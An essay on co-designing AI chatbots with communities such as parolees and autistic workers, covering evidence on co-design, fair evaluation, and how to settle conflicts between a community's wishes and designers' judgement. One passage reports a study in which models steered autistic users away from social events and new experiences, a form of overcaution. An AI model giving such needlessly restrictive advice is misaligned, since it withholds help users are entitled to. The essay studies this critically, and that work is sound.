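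Health researchers have studied co-design for longer, and their results are mixed. *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions*, a review of projects for Pacific populations, found that 19 of 21 studies reported positive outcomes. Many had no randomised comparison, so some patients might have improved anyway. *Co-designing care for multimorbidity* (Sumner, Ng and colleagues, 2024) found 13 eligible reports on co-designed care for people with several long-term illnesses, and only two gave any health outcomes.

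*Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* (Wiles, Kay and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 randomised trials. Four large trials showed that fewer newborns died when service users helped develop and deliver care for pregnant women, although deaths among the mothers did not fall. Other trials found that involving patients made information leaflets clearer and more relevant. Wiles and colleagues judged all 23 trials to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

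An Australian trial is a useful counterexample because participants liked the process and the researchers measured the outcome carefully. In *The CORE study*, Palmer, Chondros and colleagues (2021) worked with nine teams that supported people with severe mental illness. The teams began co-design in a random order, three at a time, so those still waiting provided a comparison. Service users, carers and staff trained for six hours and then designed improvements over three two-hour meetings. They said they valued being heard and sharing in decisions.

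The researchers tracked the recovery of 287 service users with a questionnaire scored from 24 to 120. Average scores were 1.7 points lower with co-design than without, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.8 points lower to 0.4 points higher, which rules out the 5.4-point gain the trial was designed to detect. The interviewers who collected the scores did not know which teams had started co-design, so they were unlikely to have favoured either result.

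Most of the teams' changes were small, such as newsletters, new voicemail messages, better websites and a more welcoming reception area. Many service users rarely read email or websites. A newsletter would probably not speed the recovery of someone who has lived with mental illness for 18 years, the average in the trial. The trial is therefore evidence that we shouldn't expect much from co-design when participants can change only minor things. It compared co-designed changes with the usual service, so it doesn't show whether managers would have chosen better changes.

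Two reviews compare projects with and without co-design. *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games* (DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 58 games that promoted healthy habits. Games that users had helped to design from an early stage changed players' behaviour by 0.075 standard deviations relative to a control group, compared with 0.520 for games that users had only tested. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep* (Sandborg, Reese and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 digital programmes for parents of young children. Sixteen of the 24 programmes with co-design showed some evidence of an effect (67%), as did ten of the 14 without it (71%).

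These figures do not show that co-design makes a product worse, because the design methods were not randomly assigned. Teams may choose co-design for groups that are especially hard to reach or habits that are especially hard to change. The games also did better when users had helped design the challenge, and worse when they had helped design the characters and the game world. DeSmet and colleagues doubt that a direct experiment would be practical, because designers may learn only during the process what they need to hold constant.

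### A fairer test

A fair test of a co-designed system needs questions that the participants did not use to build it. *Botender* (2025) recommends rerunning an AI agent after each design change on cases the community has already resolved. This catches changes that break old rules, but the agent may still fail on new cases. For the Second Life chatbot, people on parole who took no part in the design could write new questions, including some on topics that the constitution never mentions. The designers should not see these questions until the system is finished.

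The community also needs to help decide what counts as a good answer. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), blind participants wanted pictures of braille notetakers (small devices for writing and reading notes) to show a braille keyboard. Many real notetakers have an ordinary keyboard, so an outsider would have marked a picture with either keyboard as correct. The study suggests that a language model could draft the marking criteria and community members could check them, with more thorough work if the members' views differ widely from the draft.

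When members compare the chatbot with an ordinary one, as the Collective Intelligence Project recommends, they should not know which answers come from which. This removes some of the effect of people's attachment to their own work. The results should cover each person as well as the whole group. If 80% of members prefer the community's chatbot but most of those who have been sent back to prison prefer the ordinary one, the overall figure would hide a serious problem.

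The designers also need to measure what happens after a system is released. Low use was a warning sign for the Community Models chatbots, but heavy use would not have proved that they helped. Staying out of prison matters most to people on parole, but a small community can rarely measure a chatbot's effect on this. Suppose 20% of people using an ordinary chatbot returned to prison within a year, and the community's version reduced this to 15%. A trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Second Life Project is far too small for that, so its members would have to measure something more immediate, such as whether users spoke to a lawyer before an important deadline, or join with other organisations to run a larger trial.

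Someone the designers did not choose should carry out the assessment. Wiles and colleagues found some evidence that satisfaction surveys give slightly different results when service users conduct the interviews instead of staff. A parolee may be reluctant to tell the person who built the chatbot that it is useless, especially if that person also helps run the house where the parolee lives. The members could choose the assessor and the funder could pay, as long as the funder cannot block publication of the results.

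Users' opinions would still belong in such a test, because only users can say whether an answer felt patronising or whether they would trust the chatbot with a secret. Their approval would be stronger evidence after they had used the chatbot for several months and seen its mistakes as well as its successes. If it kept them out of prison but they found it insulting, that result would not show that they were wrong to object.

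## What to do when the community's wishes and the designers' judgement conflict

People who call an AI system designed with a community "well aligned" may mean that it follows the community's wishes, that it is good for the community's members, or that it is acceptable to others whom it affects. For example, a chatbot that kept parolees out of prison but insulted them would help them without doing what they had asked for. When a community and its designers disagree, the community is often talking about whether the system follows its wishes, while the designers are talking about the welfare of its members or of other people.

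In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They suggest that an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits the user when asked and in the way the user expects. This definition excludes both an assistant that overrides users for their own good and one that obediently helps them ruin themselves. They also want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", because users may direct them against other people.

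A community's chatbot doesn't quite fit this scheme. The user is only one member of the community, and she may have voted against the rule that the chatbot applies to her. The chatbot also usually has two developers: the team that works with the community and the company that made the base model.

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives three reasons why an AI system shouldn't simply satisfy the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should behave. And their preferences adapt to their circumstances. A designer could cite any of these reasons against a community's request, but some justify a refusal much better than others.

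### A rule that harms outsiders

In an invented example, the members of the Second Life Project vote to have their chatbot help them find the people they harmed, so that they can apologise. A woman who moved house after a violent robbery could be terrified by even a kind letter from the man who robbed her. Most of the members might be sincere, but a few users might want her address for another reason.

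Designers have their best case for refusing a community's request when the system would harm someone who had no vote on it. Gabriel and Keeling observe that several commentators implicitly rely on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people could use AI as they liked provided they didn't use it to harm others. The argument for community control also supports refusing, since the person harmed would have to live with the consequences of a decision they had no part in.

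Designers can apply the word "harm" too broadly, though. A parole agent might complain that the rule about calling a lawyer first harms the public because the agent learns about problems later. But people on parole are allowed to consult a lawyer, and as long as they still meet any duty to report, the rule doesn't deprive the agent of anything the agent was entitled to.

The designers don't represent victims either, so they should ask an organisation that does. They should also ask the members what the rule is for. California's corrections department keeps a bank of apology letters and passes them on only to victims who want them. The chatbot could help a member write a letter and find out whether the bank would accept it.

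### A majority's rule that harms some members

The members of an immigrant association might vote for the rule "In family disputes, suggest the elders before the police". This closely resembles the parolees' rule about lawyers, and the reason for it may be just as good if the police have treated the group badly. But the chatbot could then follow the rule when a woman says her husband beats her, and suggest the elders before the police.

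The philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguishes "external protections", which shield a minority group from the decisions of the larger society, from "internal restrictions", which limit the freedom of the group's own members. He argues that liberals can accept some external protections but should reject internal restrictions. The rule about elders is both, because it protects the association from the police and keeps the woman away from them.

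Susan Moller Okin argued in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) that Kymlicka's approach misses much of the harm, because a group may give women formal equal rights and still control them at home, where outsiders seldom look. Since the people who speak for a group are often older men, she wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation about the group's rights. Designers could follow her advice by asking the association's women about the rule without the elders present, though some of the women might still support it.

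Kymlicka also warns that judging a restriction unjust does not by itself give liberals the authority to impose their own rules on the group. Designers who decline to write a rule impose much less than a state would, since the association can look for another programmer. But the chatbot still has to answer the woman. It could always give her the emergency number and a domestic violence hotline, then mention the elders as another option, with a warning that they may speak to her husband. If she fears deportation, she may have good reason to prefer the hotline to both the elders and the police.

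Designers cannot always avoid such conflicts by letting each member decide what the chatbot says to them. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this kind of control can clash even with a wish everyone shares, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies his theorem to people whose ratings train language models. Suppose a chatbot can send a daily prayer to one of two members, Ray or Luis, or to neither. Ray dislikes the prayers, but would rather get them himself than have them sent to Luis, whom he thinks gullible. Luis enjoys them, but would rather they went to Ray, who he thinks needs them more. If each decides for himself, Ray refuses the prayers and Luis accepts them, even though both would prefer that they went to Ray instead of Luis.

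| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Nobody gets the prayer | Ray gets it | Luis gets it |
| Luis | Ray gets it | Luis gets it | Nobody gets the prayer |

If Ray controls his own phone, sending the prayer to nobody ranks above sending it to Ray. If Luis controls his, sending it to Luis ranks above sending it to nobody. But both men would rather send it to Ray than to Luis. Each option therefore ranks below another, so none respects both men's control over their own phones and their shared preference.

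The contradiction disappears if the chatbot ignores what each man wants for the other's phone. In the association's vote, husbands had a say in what the chatbot would tell wives who asked for help. Designers have good reason to give the husbands' wishes no weight when a wife is in danger.

### A preference that experts think is bad for people

*It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) found a sharp difference between what autistic workers wanted from a chatbot and what a professional thought of its advice. The researchers asked 11 autistic adults to discuss their communication problems at work with two chatbots. One ran on GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student posing as a chatbot. The researchers said both were automated so that participants would feel free to criticise them.

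Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. They rated its helpfulness 5.75 on average and the student's 4.2, on a scale from one to seven. After six sessions the researchers matched the length and speed of the two sets of replies more closely, and the preference remained. Participants liked the model's numbered lists, privacy and earnest tone. Five said they had no other reliable help with communication at work. One described her mother's reaction to such problems as "50/50 dangerous".

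A counsellor who trains autistic job-seekers then spent two and a half hours reviewing the conversations. She found much of the model's advice similar to her own, but some of it misleading. The model told one person to be approachable without explaining how. It tended to assume that a difficult meeting with a supervisor would go well, so the worker would have no plan if the supervisor said no. It also told a veterinary assistant to put the patient's satisfaction first, and the counsellor feared the assistant could overexert herself as a result.

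GPT-4 is long out of date, and one counsellor's views may not represent those of her profession. The participants compared the model with a student, so they might still have preferred a trained coach to either. Nobody checked what happened when people followed the advice at work. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (2026) reports that researchers still have a limited understanding of how technology helps people handle unclear expectations in real jobs.

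Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" if poor options have shaped it. Jon Elster introduced the term, using the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Almost half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in 40 widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. A government that relied on these answers would have helped the men.

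Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their conditions. Afterwards they protested to the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum rejects the view that every existing preference should count equally, because that view would have left the women without water as long as they didn't ask for it. She also rejects the view that people's wishes are irrelevant. It matters to her that the women were happy with the changes and wouldn't have gone back.

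In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) doubts that such women had deformed preferences. Jayamma, another woman in Nussbaum's book, hauled bricks for unfair wages and didn't protest. Baber argues that she would have taken a better job at once if offered one, and had sensibly stopped upsetting herself over what she couldn't change. On this account, Jayamma's preferences were fine and she needed better options. Baber also points out that Nussbaum never asked these women what they believed their rights were. Silence alone doesn't show whether someone accepts an injustice or expects a protest to fail.

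Serene Khader tries to say when outsiders may intervene without treating people as helpless. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that was formed in conditions that do not support flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining it and living in better conditions. She wants outsiders and the people concerned to work out together what should change.

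Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, all of which are possible with the autistic workers. Outsiders may think that people truly prefer something when they are only making the best of a bad situation. For example, a worker whose human resources office ignored her may prefer the chatbot only to that office. Outsiders may also overlook a forced trade-off, since accepting worse advice in return for privacy can be sensible if someone could lose their job by being open about autism. Finally, they may confuse difference with deprivation, for example by treating a preference for numbered lists as a problem to be cured.

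Khader's definition suggests that designers could test the workers' preference by offering them a free, confidential coach, showing them the counsellor's criticisms, and seeing whether they still preferred the chatbot. Even without this test, designers can see that much of the disagreement was between workers praising the chatbot's manner and a counsellor criticising its advice. A better chatbot could keep the lists and the privacy and add advice on what to do if the supervisor refuses.

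Jang and colleagues doubt that a chatbot built on a coach's best practices would give the autistic workers in their study what they wanted. Coaches encourage some conformity to workplace expectations, whereas the workers wanted help based on an understanding of their own perspective. The two groups would still disagree about, for instance, whether to force oneself to make eye contact or whether to tell an employer about one's autism. An expert can explain the likely drawbacks of each choice, but the worker should decide because they have to live with the result.

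Designers may sometimes be justified in overriding a community's wishes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that public health programmes try to change people's preferences for smoking because addiction and misinformation helped to form them. Autistic users of chatbots may face serious risks too. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts and found that ChatGPT helped people manage tasks and emotions but could also reinforce delusional thinking. A designer would be right to interrupt a conversation that was feeding a delusion, but would have much less reason to override users' wishes because a chatbot's advice about making friends at work was bland.

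Attempts to protect people can also go wrong. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), Wohn, Çarık and colleagues asked six models, all since superseded, questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day, and collected 345,000 answers. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people they interviewed found such advice affirming, while others found it infantilising. A designer who added a rule to spare autistic users stress could produce the same pattern on purpose.

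If Baber is right that the fault usually lies in the options people have, designers could also try to improve those options. *NeuroBridge* (2025) uses a language model to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating, because most existing tools require autistic people to do the adapting. One worker in the 2024 study said she needed only better descriptions of her tasks, not more hand-holding, so a chatbot's advice could have been more useful to her manager than to her.

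### A community that wants no system at all

In 2018 the city of St Paul in Minnesota, its county and its school district agreed to pool data about children and use it to predict which were at risk. Parents and community groups feared that the predictions would stigmatise children of colour and bring them closer to the criminal justice system. They wanted the officials to end the agreement rather than make the algorithm fairer, and the officials ended it early in 2019.

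Many communities are consulted too late to stop the system, and their participation then only makes it easier to introduce, as Lupetti, Zaga and Cila note in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (2026). Designers who have already spent the budget will be tempted to treat "no" as a request for improvements.

A community could be wrong to refuse. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the possibility that a whole society is in moral error, and mention the philosopher Allen Buchanan's idea that some institutions make such errors less likely. But designers make errors too, and a mistaken refusal is usually easier to recover from than a mistaken acceptance. The community can still agree later, but officials who have seen a child's pooled records can't forget them. Waiting does more harm when lives depend on the service, as with PROMPTS and its messages to mothers.

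The right to refuse also has limits within the community. The members of the Second Life Project could refuse to let a chatbot use their name, data and labour, but they could not reasonably forbid a member from asking ChatGPT about parole.

### Four rules for settling the conflict

Designers and a community could agree before they start on how to handle a dispute. They have four main options:

- *Community decides*: designers give advice, and the community has the final say.
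- *Listed harms*: the community decides, but designers may refuse requests that fall under a list both sides wrote in advance.
- *Two vetoes*: nothing goes ahead unless the community and the designers both accept it.
- *Outside body*: independent people hear both sides and decide.

The table shows the likely result of each rule in the four cases.

| Case | Community decides | Listed harms | Two vetoes | Outside body |
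|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Chatbot looks for them | No search, if the list covers their privacy | No search | Probably no search |
| Elders before police | Majority's rule stands | No such rule, if the list covers members' safety | No such rule, if designers object | Depends on whether it hears the women |
| Advice that autistic workers like | Workers keep it | Workers keep it, unless the list is very broad | Possibly no chatbot | May side with professionals |
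| No system wanted | Nothing built | Nothing built | Nothing built | Could approve it anyway |

Leaving everything to the community fails the robbed woman and the beaten wife, because other people make the decisions that endanger them. It works better for the autistic workers, provided they have heard the counsellor's criticisms, and for a community that does not want a system.

A list of harms needs precise wording. Designers can apply "helps to locate someone who has not agreed to be found", but "acts against members' interests" would let them refuse anything they disliked. Even a precise list will miss harms that nobody foresaw, and one written by the designers and the elders might not mention wives at all. People whom the system could endanger therefore need to help write the list, as Okin's argument implies.

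Whether it is fair to give each side a veto depends on what happens after somebody uses it. Suppose designers block the chatbot that autistic workers like, and the workers block a stricter version. The workers will probably go back to an ordinary chatbot, which may have the same faults as the one the designers blocked. A veto also favours whoever can wait longer. A company can drop the project and start another, while a worker with a difficult meeting on Monday needs help by then.

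An outside body can hear from people whom both sides have overlooked. However, somebody has to choose and pay its members, and a panel of professionals may make the mistakes that Khader describes. Its powers may also be too narrow. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, but Meta may reject its advice about the underlying policy. A body with similar powers could correct one answer from the association's chatbot but could not require a change to the rule about elders.

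A combination would handle the four cases better. The community would decide by default, including whether to build a system at all. Designers could refuse requests on a short list, and an outsider would settle disputes about whether the list applied. If the community refused to have any system, the outsider could check that the refusal really came from the community, but couldn't overturn it for being unwise. Some people would still follow bad advice because they liked it. Preventing that entirely would require letting designers overrule every choice they considered mistaken.

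### The company behind the base model

Even when a community and its designers agree, the rules of the base model's provider may prevent them from carrying out their plan. OpenAI's usage policies, effective 29 October 2025, prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's usage policy of 15 September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review legal guidance before it reaches consumers.

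A chatbot that tells the parolee with the drink-driving charge to call a lawyer probably complies with both policies. One that tells him whether his parole conditions require him to report the arrest by tomorrow may not, although he could need that information most. The providers' caution is reasonable, since a wrong answer could send him back to prison. But he might have no lawyer to ask tonight, and a volunteer attorney might take days to review the answer.

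The provider's policy works like a list of harms that designers can veto, except that the community had no part in writing it. The provider writes one policy for a vast number of users and can change it for all of them at once. Gabriel and Keeling warn that assistants may be insensitive to local values and to the needs of particular groups, and a rule that suits most customers may have this flaw. Elmqvist and colleagues raise the question of how to govern base models democratically but don't claim to answer it.

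The designers could ask the provider for an exception, move to another provider or download a model. Downloading doesn't always remove the restrictions. For example, Meta forbids using its downloadable Llama models for the unlicensed practice of law. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 don't list forbidden uses, though the community must still obey the law.

Designers should go through the provider's policy with members before anyone votes on a constitution. Otherwise, members may approve a rule that the designers cannot carry out without breaching their contract. The base model may also refuse a question without explaining why, and members who don't know about the provider's rules may think their own designers dropped the rule they voted for.

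### Open refusals and silent changes

Suppose the designers tell the Second Life members that they won't build a tool for finding victims. They explain that they're worried about the victims' safety, offer help with apology letters instead, and name someone outside the team who can review the decision within a month. The members can then appeal, accept the alternative or take their constitution to another developer.

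Suppose the designers agree to the tool at the meeting, then quietly instruct the chatbot to reply that it has found nobody of that name. The victims are equally safe, since a user sees no address in either case, but the members now believe they have the system they asked for. They can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and a man may spend months looking for someone the chatbot never searched for.

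Only the silent change is designer capture, because the designers follow their own aims while still describing the decision as shared. The open refusal also fails the counterfactual test, since nothing the members wanted would have produced the search tool, but the designers admit that the decision was theirs.

Designers who openly refused every request would simply be designing *for* the community, like a parole department that writes its own handbook.

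A refusal can also look more open than it is. An appeal is of little use if it goes to the manager who made the original decision. The stated reason may be false, for instance if the designers cite safety when a funder is worried about publicity. Members could test the reason by asking whether the designers would refuse the same request from a paying client. If the company already sells debt collectors a tool for finding people, its concern for the victims' privacy is hard to believe.

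Designers occasionally have to act before they can explain. If a chatbot has started giving out victims' addresses, they should switch off its search that night and tell the members in the morning. If they say nothing and a member notices the change six months later, the members will have good reason to call it capture.
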